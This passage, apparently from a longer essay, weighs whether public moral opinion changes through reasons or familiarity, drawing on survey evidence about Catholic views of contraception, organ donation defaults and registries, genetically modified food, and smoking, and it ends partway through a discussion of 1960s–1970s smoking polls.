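Catholic theology gives some weight to the "sense of the faithful", the idea that believers as a body can recognize religious truth. Fuchs and colleagues cited it as one reason for change, writing that ordinary Catholics did not believe that a true teaching could condemn couples to long and often heroic abstinence.

A Catholic World Report article replies that this argument leads to absurd conclusions. Catholics once agreed that contraception was wrong, so if their opinion shows what is true, either contraception was wrong before the encyclical and acceptable afterward, or the Holy Spirit changed his mind. The article says Catholic opinion changed because Planned Parenthood, wealthy foundations and parts of the media campaigned after the Second World War to change American attitudes to sex, and the pill and the sexual revolution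 then completed the change.

His history has problems. He says that an "overwhelming majority" of American Catholics still agreed with the teaching not long before the encyclical, and he cites Greeley for the 1963 figures. But Greeley's survey that year found that 45 percent approved of contraception. Perl also places the change among Catholics before the sexual revolution. And in 1937, before the supposed campaign began, 73 percent of Americans told Gallup that government clinics should provide birth control to married people who wanted it, according to Conscience. By 1983, 90 percent thought that information about birth control should be available to anyone who wanted it. These questions were about access, not morality, but the answers suggest that Catholics were moving toward a view their neighbors had held for decades.

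The logical point is sound, however, against anyone who treats a majority as proof, which Curran does not do. He writes that the church should not base its teaching on what most Catholics think or do, but that their practice may be one way the Holy Spirit teaches the church. He adds that the church has changed its moral teaching before, on subjects including lending at interest and religious freedom.

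A defender of Curran can also explain why the later disagreement might count for more than the earlier agreement. Catholics who agreed with the ban in 1953 had mostly learned it from the church and would probably have agreed whether or not it was correct, so their agreement added little to what the bishops had already said. Those who rejected the ban in 1974 were going against what they had been taught. But they also wanted smaller families and lived among Protestants who used contraception, and both could have led them to reject a true teaching.

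Lay experience also bears on some parts of the dispute more than others. Couples can observe whether contraception has made a husband less respectful or whether abstinence has strained a marriage, but not whether God joined the two meanings of sex. Yet Paul VI wrote that people of his time were particularly capable of seeing that this teaching agreed with human reason. That claim is hard to reconcile with how few of them came to that view.

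The minority report of the Papal Commission quotes Pope Pius XI's 1930 warning that the desire for pleasure easily deceives people about marriage. This could explain why married couples dissented, but it is a weaker explanation for priests, who had no spouse and no use for contraceptives. According to Curran, a 1969 survey found that only 13 percent of priests refused absolution to penitents who practiced contraception. Some of the others may have thought contraception a sin but been lenient with people in a difficult position. But many priests disagreed with the teaching, as Archbishop John Quinn, president of the US bishops' conference, told a synod in Rome in 1980.

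## Organ donation: opinion, registration and the default

In many countries people are registered as organ donors unless they opt out, whereas couples have to choose to use contraception. A change in the default can therefore greatly change registration figures without anyone changing their mind. Whether people approve of donation, whether they are registered as donors, and how many organs surgeons receive need to be measured separately.

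### Approval since the first heart transplant

Christiaan Barnard transplanted the first human heart in Cape Town in December 1967. The next month, 70 percent of Americans told Gallup they would be willing to have their heart or other vital organs donated to medical science when they died. Hardly anyone had had time to get used to heart transplants, although surgeons had been transplanting kidneys for more than a decade.

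The main argument about brain death came later. Surgeons need organs that have had a blood supply until shortly before removal, but doctors had traditionally declared death when the heart stopped. In August 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee proposed that doctors should also declare a patient dead when the brain had permanently stopped working, even if a ventilator kept the heart beating. If such a patient is already dead, removing the heart does not kill anyone. Critics reply that the patient's body can still heal wounds and fight infection. They also point out that one of the committee's stated reasons was controversy over obtaining organs, which explains why doctors wanted a new definition but doesn't show that it is correct.

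This argument can't have produced the majority that Gallup found seven months earlier. It answered a narrower objection, that taking a beating heart is killing, and gave hospitals and legislators grounds to allow the practice. We can't tell from polls how many people it convinced, because Gallup's question presupposed that the donor was dead.

Later surveys show high and steady approval. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees transplantation, has surveyed support since 1993. Its *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices* (2025) reports support of 93.5 percent in 1993, 92.9 in 2005, 94.9 in 2012, 90.4 in 2019 and 92.7 in 2025. The dip in 2019 coincided with a change from telephone interviews alone to a mixture of telephone and web. Writers often quote 85 percent for 1993, which would match HRSA's figure if about 9 percent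 of respondents had been undecided and HRSA had left them out.

American City & County's *U.S. Public Is Taking Action to Support Organ Donation* reports that the share of Americans who had given permission on a driver's license or donor card rose from 28 percent in 1993 to 53 percent in 2005, while support stayed flat. In 2025, 54 percent said they had signed up. The number of actual donors rose 87 percent between 2015 and 2024, with little of the increase due to changes in support or registration. HRSA attributes the increase to medical advances and the expansion of donation after circulatory death, in which doctors withdraw life support and declare death once the patient's circulation has stopped.

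HRSA's survey can also be used to estimate how many Americans want to be donors themselves, not just how many approve of donation. Of the 46 percent who had not signed up or were unsure, 47 percent said they would definitely or probably want their organs donated. Adding them to the registered donors gives about 75 percent (54 + 0.46 × 47). That is 18 points below the share who approve of donation and not far above the 70 percent who were willing to donate in January 1968. The questions differ, but the figures give little sign that half a century of familiarity made people much more willing to donate.

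The share of Americans who said that a payment would make them more likely to donate their organs after death rose steadily, from 12 percent in 1993 to 41 percent in 2025. Federal law has banned the sale of organs since 1984, so Americans can't have gotten used to such payments by seeing them in practice. But people who would respond to a payment may still think it wrong to offer one.

### Three ways of asking

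The best-known evidence on defaults in organ donation comes from an online experiment that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003. They asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be a donor. One group was told that newcomers were donors only if they opted in, a second was told that they were donors unless they opted out, and a third had to choose with no default. The share who agreed to be donors was about twice as high under opt-out as under opt-in.

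Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the experiment with a much larger American sample. They analyzed data from 1,920 people, 1,446 of whom took part in the direct comparison.

| Form of the question | Agreed to donate, 2003 | Agreed to donate, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 42% | 62.5% |
| No default | 79% | 69.7% |
| Opt-out | 82% | 73.5% |

The group with no default matters because comparing opt-in with opt-out can't show whether opt-in leaves out people who want to donate or opt-out includes people who don't. In 2003, people who had to choose agreed to donate almost as often as people under opt-out, and the difference was not statistically significant. This suggested that the opt-out result was close to what people wanted and that opt-in left out many willing donors.

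That conclusion was uncertain because each group had only about fifty people. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference between opt-out and no default could have been anywhere from 18 points in favor of opt-out to 12 points against it.

The replication gives a better estimate. If nobody deliberately goes against a default, 62.5 percent of people would agree under either default, 26.5 percent would refuse under either, and 11 percent would go along with whichever they were given. Judging by the group with no default, those 11 in every hundred people would split into about 7 who would agree if they had to choose and 4 who would refuse. On these figures, opt-out wrongly counts about 4 people in a hundred as willing, and opt-in wrongly counts about 7 as unwilling. The 4-point figure is within sampling error of zero.

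Even a choice made without a default doesn't amount to endorsement, since nobody explained the facts or the arguments to these people. The choice was also hypothetical, and saying yes had no consequences for them.

### Why people stay with the default

Effort is the simplest explanation for the default's effect. Leaving a registry can mean finding and mailing a form, and even thinking about one's own death is unpleasant enough to put off. Paperwork can't be the whole explanation, because the default still made a difference in the experiments, where people could change their status with a click. But it may explain why the gap between countries is so much larger than the gap in the experiments. In the European data Johnson and Goldstein collected, 4 to 28 percent of people counted as consenting in opt-in countries, compared with 86 to nearly 100 percent in opt-out countries.

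People can also take a default as advice. McKenzie and colleagues found in 2006 that most of the American students they asked took the donation default as a sign of what policymakers recommended. A woman who trusts the health ministry has some reason to follow its recommendation, beyond mere habit, if its officials know more than she does about how many people die waiting for organs. But she would have accepted the opposite default just as readily, so her donor status is evidence of her trust in the ministry and only weak evidence of her view of donation.

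The remaining explanation is that the default sets the reference point from which people judge gains and losses, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A non-donor by default may think of donating as giving up part of his body, while a donor by default may think of leaving the registry as abandoning a patient. Davidai and colleagues found in 2012 that people saw donating in an opt-in country as more like leaving half of one's estate to charity than leaving 5 percent, and refusing in an opt-out country as more like skipping a child's graduation than skipping a baseball game.

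Whether a default can reveal what people think depends on which of these mechanisms is at work. If effort is the cause, people may already have a view that the default hides. If the reference point is the cause, their view itself depends on the default, and there may be no answer to what they thought beforehand. Some people have no view at all. When Virginia required drivers to choose, about 24 percent of the first million said they were undecided.

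### What a registration reveals

Registration under an opt-out system would be better evidence of consent if people knew about the system, because someone who doesn't know they are registered hasn't chosen to stay registered. A 2019 systematic review by Molina-Pérez and colleagues found that people in opt-out countries tend to be less aware of their country's rule than people in opt-in countries.

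It is also implausible that nearly everyone on an opt-out registry wants to donate. In a 2009 European Commission survey of 27 countries, 55 percent of respondents were willing to donate their organs, 27 percent were not and 18 percent were unsure. Yet in Austria, which has an opt-out system, 99.5 percent of people count as registered. In the United States, 37 percent told HRSA that they would leave an opt-out registry. Since 93 percent support donation, at least 30 percent must both support it and intend to opt out. If Americans behaved like Austrians, most of those who intend to opt out would not do so.

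Ordinary people seem to understand this. In *Underlying Wishes and Nudged Choices*, Lin, Osman and colleagues (2018) told American and European participants that someone who had died was registered as a donor, and asked how likely it was that the person had truly wanted to donate. Participants inferred a stronger wish when the person had opted in or had been required to choose than when the person had been a donor by default. The result was the same for participants from opt-in and opt-out countries.

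Their inference is sensible. Suppose that 70 percent of a population want to donate. If the default puts 99.5 percent of the population on the registry, only about 70 percent of registered people want to donate. If only people who want to donate sign up, the share is close to 100 percent.

Families in many countries can veto a donation. A widow who knows that her husband signed a donor card can follow his decision, but if he was registered only by default, she has to guess what he wanted. Lin and colleagues argue that this ambiguity contributes to vetoes. An opt-out system can therefore register many more people while making each registration less persuasive to the family.

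### Asking people for a real decision

Many American states have begun requiring people to say yes or no, which would seem to avoid the problem. Kessler and Roth (2025) tested this approach in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*. They connected their software to the Massachusetts donor registry so that the 1,043 residents who took part could change their actual status. Half could tick a box to change it, and the other half had to answer yes or no.

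Requiring an answer did not increase registration. In the whole sample, 73 percent were registered at the end, whichever question they had seen. Kessler and Roth then examined three states that had switched between the two kinds of question and again found an effect close to zero. Their Massachusetts experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but not one as large as the 37 points in the 2003 experiment. They did not test an opt-out default, which American law does not permit.

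These results weaken the idea that, under opt-in, many unregistered people have already decided to donate and only need a push to register. All the participants had a Massachusetts license, permit or identity card, so they had already had a chance to register. When asked again in the experiment, 73 percent of the unregistered people still did not join, even though joining took only a click.

But not registering isn't a firm refusal either, since 27 percent of the unregistered participants joined. Only 6 of the 666 existing donors left. Actively registering is therefore much better evidence of a lasting wish to donate than not registering is of a lasting objection. Participants may have felt that the researchers wanted them to join, although the same share joined online as in person.

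In the experiment's first wave, Kessler and Roth also showed some participants a list of the organs a donor can give. The list raised registration among previously unregistered people by about 12 percentage points, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. Those who saw the list gave higher estimates of how many lives one donor could save, so they may have been responding to a reason.

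A separate experiment asked 803 people what relatives should do after someone dies. If the dead person had not ticked a box, 38 percent said the family should donate the organs, compared with 27 percent if the person had answered no. Requiring an answer therefore makes refusals clearer as well as agreements, which helps in finding out what people think but is a drawback if the only aim is to get more organs.

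### Countries that changed the default

Spain's donation rate began to rise only about ten years after its 1979 opt-out law, which is usually cited as a success. Spanish experts credit the way hospitals organize donation, along with public education and efforts to build trust. Spain has one of the highest donation rates in the world, yet in the 2009 European survey it ranked only 13th in the share of people willing to donate. Brazil adopted an opt-out law in 1997 and later dropped it because it was thought to have increased distrust of the health system.

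Comparing countries at a single time can mislead, because those with opt-out laws may also have better transplant services. In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) instead followed countries over time. They compared changes in donation rates in six countries that switched from opt-in to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 (the Slovak Republic, Argentina, Wales, England, the Netherlands and Scotland) with changes in 18 that kept opt-in. This method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends if none had switched.

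The number of people who donated after death rose by 1.21 per million inhabitants, or 7 percent, which was not statistically significant. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect could range from a fall of 0.70 to a rise of 3.12 per million. The number of living donors, who usually give a kidney, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29 percent, a significant drop. The total number of donors did not change significantly.

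The pandemic may explain some of the fall in living donation. England, the Netherlands and Scotland all switched in 2020 or 2021, when many hospitals postponed operations on living donors because of it. The comparison countries had the pandemic too, but they may have postponed fewer operations. But Güntürkün and colleagues found a fall in every country that switched, including the three that did so years earlier.

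One proposed explanation for the fall in living donation under opt-out is that people believe fewer living donors are needed. In a survey and three experiments, people tended to think that the supply of organs was closer to sufficient under opt-out, and those who thought so were less willing to donate while alive. If this explanation is right, people were responding to a reason, though a mistaken one. They could still think donation was good while believing that their kidney was no longer needed.

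The main lesson for the dispute between reasons and familiarity is that opinion, registration and actual donation are only weakly connected. A change of law can put almost everyone on a registry overnight, too fast for argument or familiarity to have changed their views, while the number of organs donated after death barely rises. Someone who looked only at the registry would wrongly conclude that moral views had changed.

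### Reports of unsafe organ removal

Reports from 2025 make it possible to test whether acceptance falls when evidence of harm appears. In July, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2025) announced that a federal investigation had found that preparations to remove organs had begun while patients showed signs of life. The investigation followed a congressional hearing about TJ Hoover, a Kentucky man who had woken up during such preparations. Investigators reviewed 351 cases handled by a Kentucky organization that arranges organ donations and is now part of Network for Hope. KVIA reports that more than 100 cases had "concerning features", and 73 of the patients had neurological signs incompatible with donation. According to *HHS reforms organ procurement* in Becker's Hospital Review, 28 patients may still have been alive when preparations began.

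The surgeons did not remove organs in these cases. But Fierce Healthcare's *HHS moves to decertify Miami organ transplant group* describes a New York Times report, also from July 2025, about a woman whose heart was found to be active after surgeons had cut into her chest. The Times had interviewed 55 medical workers in 19 states.

Many people responded by leaving donor registries. The Economic Standard cites an August 2025 Newsweek report that removals had risen by 700 percent. It also cites a figure of 412 removals a day, from Donate Life America, a group that promotes donation. A 700 percent increase is an eightfold rise, so the earlier rate would have been about 50 a day.

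Removals rose steeply but involved few people. If 54 percent of American adults are registered, there are roughly 140 million registered donors. At 412 removals a day, about 150,000 would leave in a year, or around one in a thousand.

Those who left the registry responded to evidence that bore directly on a fear many people already had. In HRSA's survey, which ended five months before the announcement, 16 percent of the people who were willing to sign up but had not done so said they worried that doctors would not treat them if they were in serious medical need. But people can leave the registry without changing their moral view of donation, since they can admire donation while distrusting their local procurement organization.

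It is harder to tell why other people stayed registered. Some may have judged that 73 cases at one organization posed little risk to them, which would be a reasonable response to the evidence. Others had not heard the news, or meant to leave and never did. Staying is the default once someone has registered, so it is much weaker evidence of a person's reaction than leaving is.

Polls can't show how far approval fell. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons (ASTS) surveyed 2,000 adults in August 2025, a month after the announcement. Its *Public Attitudes Toward Organ Donation and the U.S. Transplantation System* reports that 75 percent felt positive about donation and transplantation, 58 percent were registered donors and 55 percent trusted the system. The 75 percent isn't directly comparable with HRSA's 93 percent, because HRSA had asked whether people supported or opposed donation, not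 how they felt about it. Also, 58 percent of the ASTS sample had heard no recent news about transplantation, so most of the sample had no new evidence to respond to.

In August 2026 HHS began decertifying Network for Hope (Advisory Board, 2026). A charity that promotes registration in Kentucky feared that people would lose confidence in donation, according to Z93 Country's *Kentucky organ donation group concerned after federal decertification of procurement organization* (2026). People who left the donor registry because they thought the system unsafe now have some reason to return, since the government is removing an organization that failed. But the decision also confirms that the failures were serious, so if more people leave, that would not show they were reacting only to the headlines.

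## Genetically modified food and the appeal of the natural

Most Americans eat genetically modified (GM) food because many ordinary products contain it and avoiding it takes effort. A crop is genetically modified when scientists have changed its genes directly in a laboratory, often by inserting a gene from another species. Some GM maize, for example, resists insects. GM food first went on sale in 1994. By 2018, farmers in 26 countries, led by the United States, were growing GM crops on 192 million hectares, according to *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020). The European Union had only about 121,000 hectares, nearly all in Spain.

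More Americans came to think GM food was unhealthy even after living with it for a long time. Familiarity with a technology therefore does not always lead people to accept it.

### Opinion and the safety evidence

| Place | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Support for developing GM food | 50% (1996), 39% (1999), 42% (2002), 32% (2005), 26% (2010) |
| European Union | Worried about GM ingredients | 63% (2005), 66% (2010) |
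| European Union | GM ingredients among main food-safety concerns | 27% (2019), 25% (2025) |
| United States | GM foods are worse for health than other foods | 39% (2016), 49% (2018), 51% (2019) |

The European figures up to 2019 come from Ichim, and the 2025 figure from *Food safety in the EU* (2025), a report for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The survey question changed between the 66 percent figure and the 27 percent figure, though Ichim takes the drop as a sign that Europeans have warmed to GM food. In 2010, interviewers asked how worried people were about each risk in turn. In the later surveys, people chose their main concerns from a list of topics they had heard of. Someone who worries about GM ingredients but worries more about pesticides could be counted in the 66 percent and not in the 27.

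The American figures begin with Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights* (2016). Pew's *Americans are narrowly divided over health effects of genetically modified foods* reports that the rise by 2018 came mainly from people who knew little about science, while those who knew a lot did not change their view. The 2019 figure, reported in Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020), shows that the rise then leveled off. Many of these opinions may be loosely held, since 26 percent of respondents chose "not sure" when Pew offered that answer in 2016.

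Evidence about health doesn't explain why Americans became more worried. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences compared disease trends in North America with those in western Europe, where people ate far less GM food, and found no sign that GM food had caused disease. *The state of the 'GMO' debate* reports that major scientific academies consider food from GM crops as safe as any other. *Rationalizing the GMO Debate* quotes a scientific review that found no validated evidence that genetic modification harms health or the environment more than other methods of plant breeding do. Yet *The role of genetic essentialism and genetics knowledge in support for eugenics* cites a survey in which only 37 percent of American adults were open to GM food, compared with 88 percent of scientists.

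Opponents may still have reasons that these reviews don't address. Some dislike the power that GM crops give to seed companies or fear for small farmers, and these objections are not about disease rates.

### How a food was made and what it contains

Many opponents of GM food say it is unnatural, which was also the most common reason American women gave in 1978 for disapproving of IVF. Naturalness bias is a preference for what seems natural that persists even when the consequences are the same. Most of the evidence for it comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. They found that Americans usually defend natural foods as healthier or better for the environment. But when they told people that the natural and artificial versions were chemically identical, most still preferred the natural one, and many said it was "just better".

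In Rozin's *The Meaning of “Natural”* (2005), students and people from the Philadelphia jury pool rated how natural things were before and after a change. They rated a cocker spaniel only a little less natural than a wolf, although breeders have altered dogs enormously. Inserting a single gene into a plant or animal lowered its rating far more, and it made little difference whether the gene came from the same species or from another kingdom of life.

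Rozin then isolated the effect of processing by asking 196 people at Philadelphia's main train station about foods that ended up exactly as they began. Some rated spring water whose minerals had been removed and put back. Others rated tomato paste that had sugar added and then removed. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the restored water about 30 points less natural than the untouched water and 6 to 8 points less acceptable. They rated the restored tomato paste about 20 points less natural and 16 points less acceptable.

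People may have doubted that all the sugar was gone, as they reasonably might with a real factory. Rozin also asked whether the food was acceptable, and a person can refuse to drink something without thinking it morally wrong. Still, the results suggest that showing people that a GM tomato has the same nutrients as an ordinary one may not win them over.

The source of a gene seems to matter more than Rozin's ratings imply. In 2010, Ichim reports, 55 percent of Europeans supported apples modified only with genes from apples or close relatives, while 33 percent supported GM apples, although scientists insert a gene in both cases. Respondents thought the apples with apple genes were more natural, and also safer and more useful. They had some reason to think so, because a breeder could in principle have produced a similar apple by crossing trees.

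### Opposition whatever the benefits

*Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports a survey of Americans whose gender, age and income matched those of the population. Of the sample, 64 percent opposed genetic modification. Among these opponents, 71 percent, or 45 percent of the sample, agreed that it should be prohibited no matter what the risks and benefits were. The researchers called them absolutists. If absolutists' answers reflect their actual views, no safety study could change their minds.

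*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, a later survey of 1,599 people in three countries by Inbar, Scott and Rozin, found that 87 percent of German opponents and 93 percent of French opponents were absolutists. Their 2019 slides put absolutists at 53 percent of all Americans surveyed, 73 percent of Germans and 85 percent of the French. Americans, who eat the most GM food, were the least opposed, as the habituation hypothesis predicts. But the causation could run the other way, because public hostility is one reason Europe grows so little GM food.

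Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, replied that absolutists do care about harm. In their reanalysis, the perceived harm of GM food explained 30 times more of the variation in absolutists' moral judgments than disgust did. They called the survey answers "empty absolutism". Someone convinced that GM food causes cancer may be unable to take seriously a question that tells her to imagine the risks are minor, and may tick "prohibit" because she still believes they are large.

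Inbar and the rest of the original team objected in *Reply to Gray & Schein (2016)* that this analysis did not examine what distinguishes absolutists from other opponents. When they compared the two groups, opponents one standard deviation higher in disgust had about 1.7 times the odds of being absolutists, compared with about 1.35 times for perceived risk. Both analyses could be right. Fear of harm may explain why people object to GM food, while disgust helps explain why some of them say that no benefit could outweigh the objection.

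People who refuse to weigh benefits may also be rejecting the question itself. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of American and Canadian views on gene editing, draws on research into "taboo trade-offs", choices that people find repugnant even to consider. A parent asked to name a price for his child would refuse, and we can infer little from his refusal about how he would act if he faced a terrible choice.

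Arguing with absolutists is a better test of whether their views are fixed. In the 2019 slides, between 9 and 31 percent of absolutists changed their minds, depending on which argument they read. A moral counter-argument seems to have worked best, succeeding about twice as often as an argument about safety. This matters to the dispute between reasons and familiarity because people who ignore evidence about consequences may still respond to other kinds of reasons. These were immediate reactions, though, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

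### What strong opponents know

Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) asked people in the United States, France and Germany how well they understood GM food, then tested their knowledge of science and genetics. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, they reported that the more extremely people opposed GM food, the lower they scored on the test and the higher they rated their own understanding. Because such people think they already understand the subject, they have little reason to look for evidence.

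Other surveys broadly support this, though *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, a British survey, found that strong supporters of genetic science were also unusually confident, but their confidence was justified. In *Public attitudes toward genetic modification in dairy cattle*, about 21 percent of the most confident participants were extremely negative about modified cattle, compared with 10 to 14 percent of less confident ones.

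Hearing the same warnings repeatedly can make people more confident in what they know. *The influence of consumers’ knowledge on their responses to genetically modified foods* (Hwang and Nam, 2020) found that people in South Korea who had seen more negative information about GM food were more likely to overestimate their knowledge, and that those who overestimated it saw greater risks. The illusory truth effect, in which repeated claims come to seem true, would produce this pattern.

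Someone who scores low on a genetics test may still have a sound objection to genetically modified food. Only 57 percent of Americans in one survey knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes, and a person who doesn't know this can hardly judge the risks of inserting a gene. But the same person may object because of seed prices and know a great deal about them, which Fernbach's test would not have detected.

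### Describing the process or the benefit

People care what a GM crop is for. American consumers rate its contribution to national food security above better nutrition or more efficient production, according to *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide*. The technique may matter too. Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species. In the 2025 European survey, 37 percent of people had heard of new food biotechnology such as genome editing, and 9 percent named it as a main concern. That is about a quarter of those who had heard of it, compared with about four in ten of those who had heard of GM ingredients.

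Cultivated meat, grown from animal cells without raising the animal, allows a cleaner comparison because experimenters can describe one product in several ways. Bryant and Dillard (2019), in *The Impact of Framing on Acceptance of Cultured Meat*, randomly assigned Americans to read about the meat's benefits to society, its similarity to ordinary meat or the advanced technology behind it. People who read about the technology had more negative attitudes and were less willing to eat it.

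This doesn't show that the other readers were manipulated. Learning that a product could spare animals gives a person a moral reason to accept it, while learning that it tastes like ordinary meat gives her a practical reason that has little bearing on whether it is right. Describing the technology may also have made the meat seem unnatural, though the product was the same in every case. Acceptance that disappears when someone explains how the meat is made would not amount to endorsement.

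Some people object to genetic modification even when they know its benefit. Researchers asked people about editing pigs' genes to make castration unnecessary, and *Is gene editing an acceptable alternative to castration in pigs?* reports that 38 percent of the opposition included an objection to genetic modification of any kind. "I don't like to change anything genetically", one participant wrote. Others feared unknown consequences.

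Familiar names also make a technology easier to accept. ISAAA's *British Gradually Changing Attitude toward GM Food* describes a 2008 survey in which people worried less about food from a microwave than about food from a "magnetron", the part of the oven that generates the waves. Those who recognized the word "microwave" also knew that millions of people had used one safely, so the result doesn't show whether the familiar name or that knowledge reassured them.

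The European Commission's most recent survey asked about foods that differ both in kind and in how they are described. Interviewers questioned 26,456 people in May and June 2026, according to Mediafax's *Fructe rezistente la secetă și alimente obținute prin tehnologii moderne*. Half would be comfortable eating produce from crops adapted to drought, pests or extreme weather, but only 34 percent would be comfortable with products from cultivated animal cells, as Politis' *Ευρωβαρόμετρο* reports. EIT Food's *Trust Report 2026*, based on 18 European countries, found that willingness to try cultivated meat fell between 2024 and 2025, while general openness to new foods rose from 28 to 31 percent.

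### Insulin from modified bacteria

People with diabetes once injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria, and it became a routine medicine with little public protest. This suggests that people do not object to genetic modification wherever it occurs.

Surveys show the same split between medicine and food. In *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU*, Gaskell compared seven uses of biotechnology and found that Europeans judged modified medicines more favorably than modified food. The less useful they thought an application was, the riskier and less morally acceptable they found it. Pincock's *More Europeans back biotech* describes a later survey of 25,000 Europeans, which found that enthusiasm for medical biotechnology had surged since 2002 while opposition to GM food persisted.

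A patient who needs insulin gets an obvious benefit, whereas a shopper gets little from maize that is easier to farm, and that is a reason to judge the two differently. But people are also squeamish about what they eat, which may be part of the explanation. In the 2026 European survey, 54 percent said they would not buy food containing an ingredient made by microorganisms, such as egg protein produced without hens, even if it met EU safety standards and was clearly labelled. Some of them presumably accept medicines made in much the same way. They may see no need for new egg protein while there are plenty of eggs, or they may feel that food should be natural but medicine need not be.

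### Eating it without knowing

Americans ate GM food for years without getting used to the idea, because most of them did not know they were eating it. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports that most consumers were little aware of its spread. Over 70 percent of Oregon voters rejected mandatory labels in 2002. The movement against GM food seemed finished by 2008 but later gained strength. The limited early opposition is weak evidence of acceptance, because many people had no opinion about GM food.

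This makes Americans' thirty years of eating GM food a poor test of whether familiarity leads to acceptance. Someone who eats corn chips every day can become familiar with GM food as such only if she knows the chips contain it.

Vermont provided a better test when it briefly required labels in 2016. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) compared opinion there with opinion elsewhere in the United States before and after the labels appeared. They estimated that the labels reduced opposition by 19 percent. Shoppers may have become used to seeing the words on ordinary products, as habituation would predict. They may also have felt more in control, or reasoned that a company willing to disclose an ingredient had nothing to hide.

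In the 2026 European survey, 59 percent of people who had heard of innovative foods were comfortable with them, compared with 32 percent of those who had not, according to Cyprus Mail's *Europeans remain wary of innovative foods despite recognising benefits* (2026). But young and educated people were also more comfortable with these foods, and they may have been more likely to have heard of them. In Pew's 2016 survey, Americans who focused on healthy eating followed news about GM food more closely than others but had similar views of its health effects.

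### Whether naturalness is a reason

Preferring natural food can be a reasonable precaution. People have eaten ordinary maize for thousands of years, long enough to notice if it made them ill, while safety testers can miss slow or rare effects. People ate partially hydrogenated vegetable oils for decades before researchers established that the trans fats in them cause heart disease. In the 2026 survey, 43 percent of Europeans cited unknown long-term health effects as a concern about innovative foods, and 35 percent said the foods were too processed or unnatural.

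But the rule of caution should weaken as evidence accumulates, and it should apply to every method of producing new foods. Breeders have long exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to create random mutations, and they sell the resulting crops with little public objection. In the 1960s conventional breeders produced the Lenape potato, which growers abandoned because it contained too much of a natural toxin. A cautious person would ask how much a new food differs from what people already eat and how well it has been tested, and she can learn only part of this from knowing whether a scientist inserted a gene.

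Other people value nature for its own sake. The scholar of religion Alan Levinovitz told the magazine Kinfolk that he had once thought of nature as a social construct, but that there must be an important difference between Yellowstone National Park and New York City. If nothing is natural, he asked, what are conservationists trying to conserve? Someone who values nature this way is not making a mistake about health, so safety reviews give her no reason to change her mind.

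A ban on GM crops is harder to justify by appeal to this value. A field of ordinary maize is already far from wilderness, since farmers cleared the land and breeders reshaped the plant over thousands of years. If a modified crop yielded more food per hectare, it could leave more land wild, and a person who cares about nature would have to weigh that benefit. She could also buy other food and ask for labels without forbidding the crop to everyone else. Someone who thinks altering genes is always wrong would reject this compromise, but would need to explain why altering them by radiation or centuries of breeding is permissible.

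## Smoking: a familiar habit that became a moral matter

Americans turned against public smoking after decades of living with it. Gallup's *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low* reports that 45 percent of adults smoked cigarettes in 1954, the highest share in a series going back to 1944. By November 2024, Marist Poll's *Time Machine* found that 49 percent of Americans said smoking around other people is never acceptable, and another 28 percent said it rarely is. If familiarity always made a practice more acceptable, opinion should have moved the other way. Some of the Marist answers are probably about manners, since Pew Research Center's *Cursing Out Loud. Pets in Stores* lists smoking alongside swearing and bringing a pet indoors.

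Tobacco had gained and lost respectability before. According to a historical review by the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health spokesman, early users who smoked for pleasure had a "faintly immoral" reputation, yet by 1776 tobacco was a valued consumer good. Around 1900, moral crusaders persuaded a dozen states to ban cigarettes. *Policies Restricting Smoking in Public Places and the Workplace* (1986) describes their claims as largely unfounded. The states had repealed all these bans by 1927. Familiarity with smoking may have contributed to the repeal, but the bans were also hard to enforce, and the public had turned against prohibiting alcohol.

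On January 11, 1964, Surgeon General Luther Terry released a report linking smoking to lung cancer and other diseases. About 42 percent of adults smoked in the mid-1960s. The share fell below 10 percent in 2024 and to 9 percent in 2025, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Cigarette smoking rate hits all-time low in the US* (2026), which attributes the decline to taxes, bans and public education as well as changing attitudes.

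Strong evidence that smoking harms other people came much later. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported that, among more than 90,000 nonsmoking wives in Japan, those married to heavy smokers died of lung cancer about twice as often as those married to nonsmokers. The Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer. This gap of about two decades makes smoking a good case for the timing test, because harm to others is a much better reason for moral condemnation than harm to oneself.

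### What changed before the second-hand smoke studies

Federal surveys put two relevant questions to American adults in 1964, 1970 and 1975.

| Share who agreed | 1964 | 1970 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette advertising should stop completely | 36% | 61% | 56% |
| Smoking should be allowed in fewer places than now | 52% | 57% | 70% |
| The same, smokers only | 34% | 42% | 51% |

Between 1964 and 1970, support for ending cigarette advertising rose by 25 points, while support for restricting where people smoke rose by only 5. We would expect this if people were responding to reasons. If cigarettes kill the people who smoke them, companies should not encourage anyone to start, but it doesn't follow that a smoker wrongs the person at the next table. After 1970, support for restrictions on smokers rose by 13 points, while support for an advertising ban slipped, perhaps because Congress had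 already taken cigarette commercials off television and radio.

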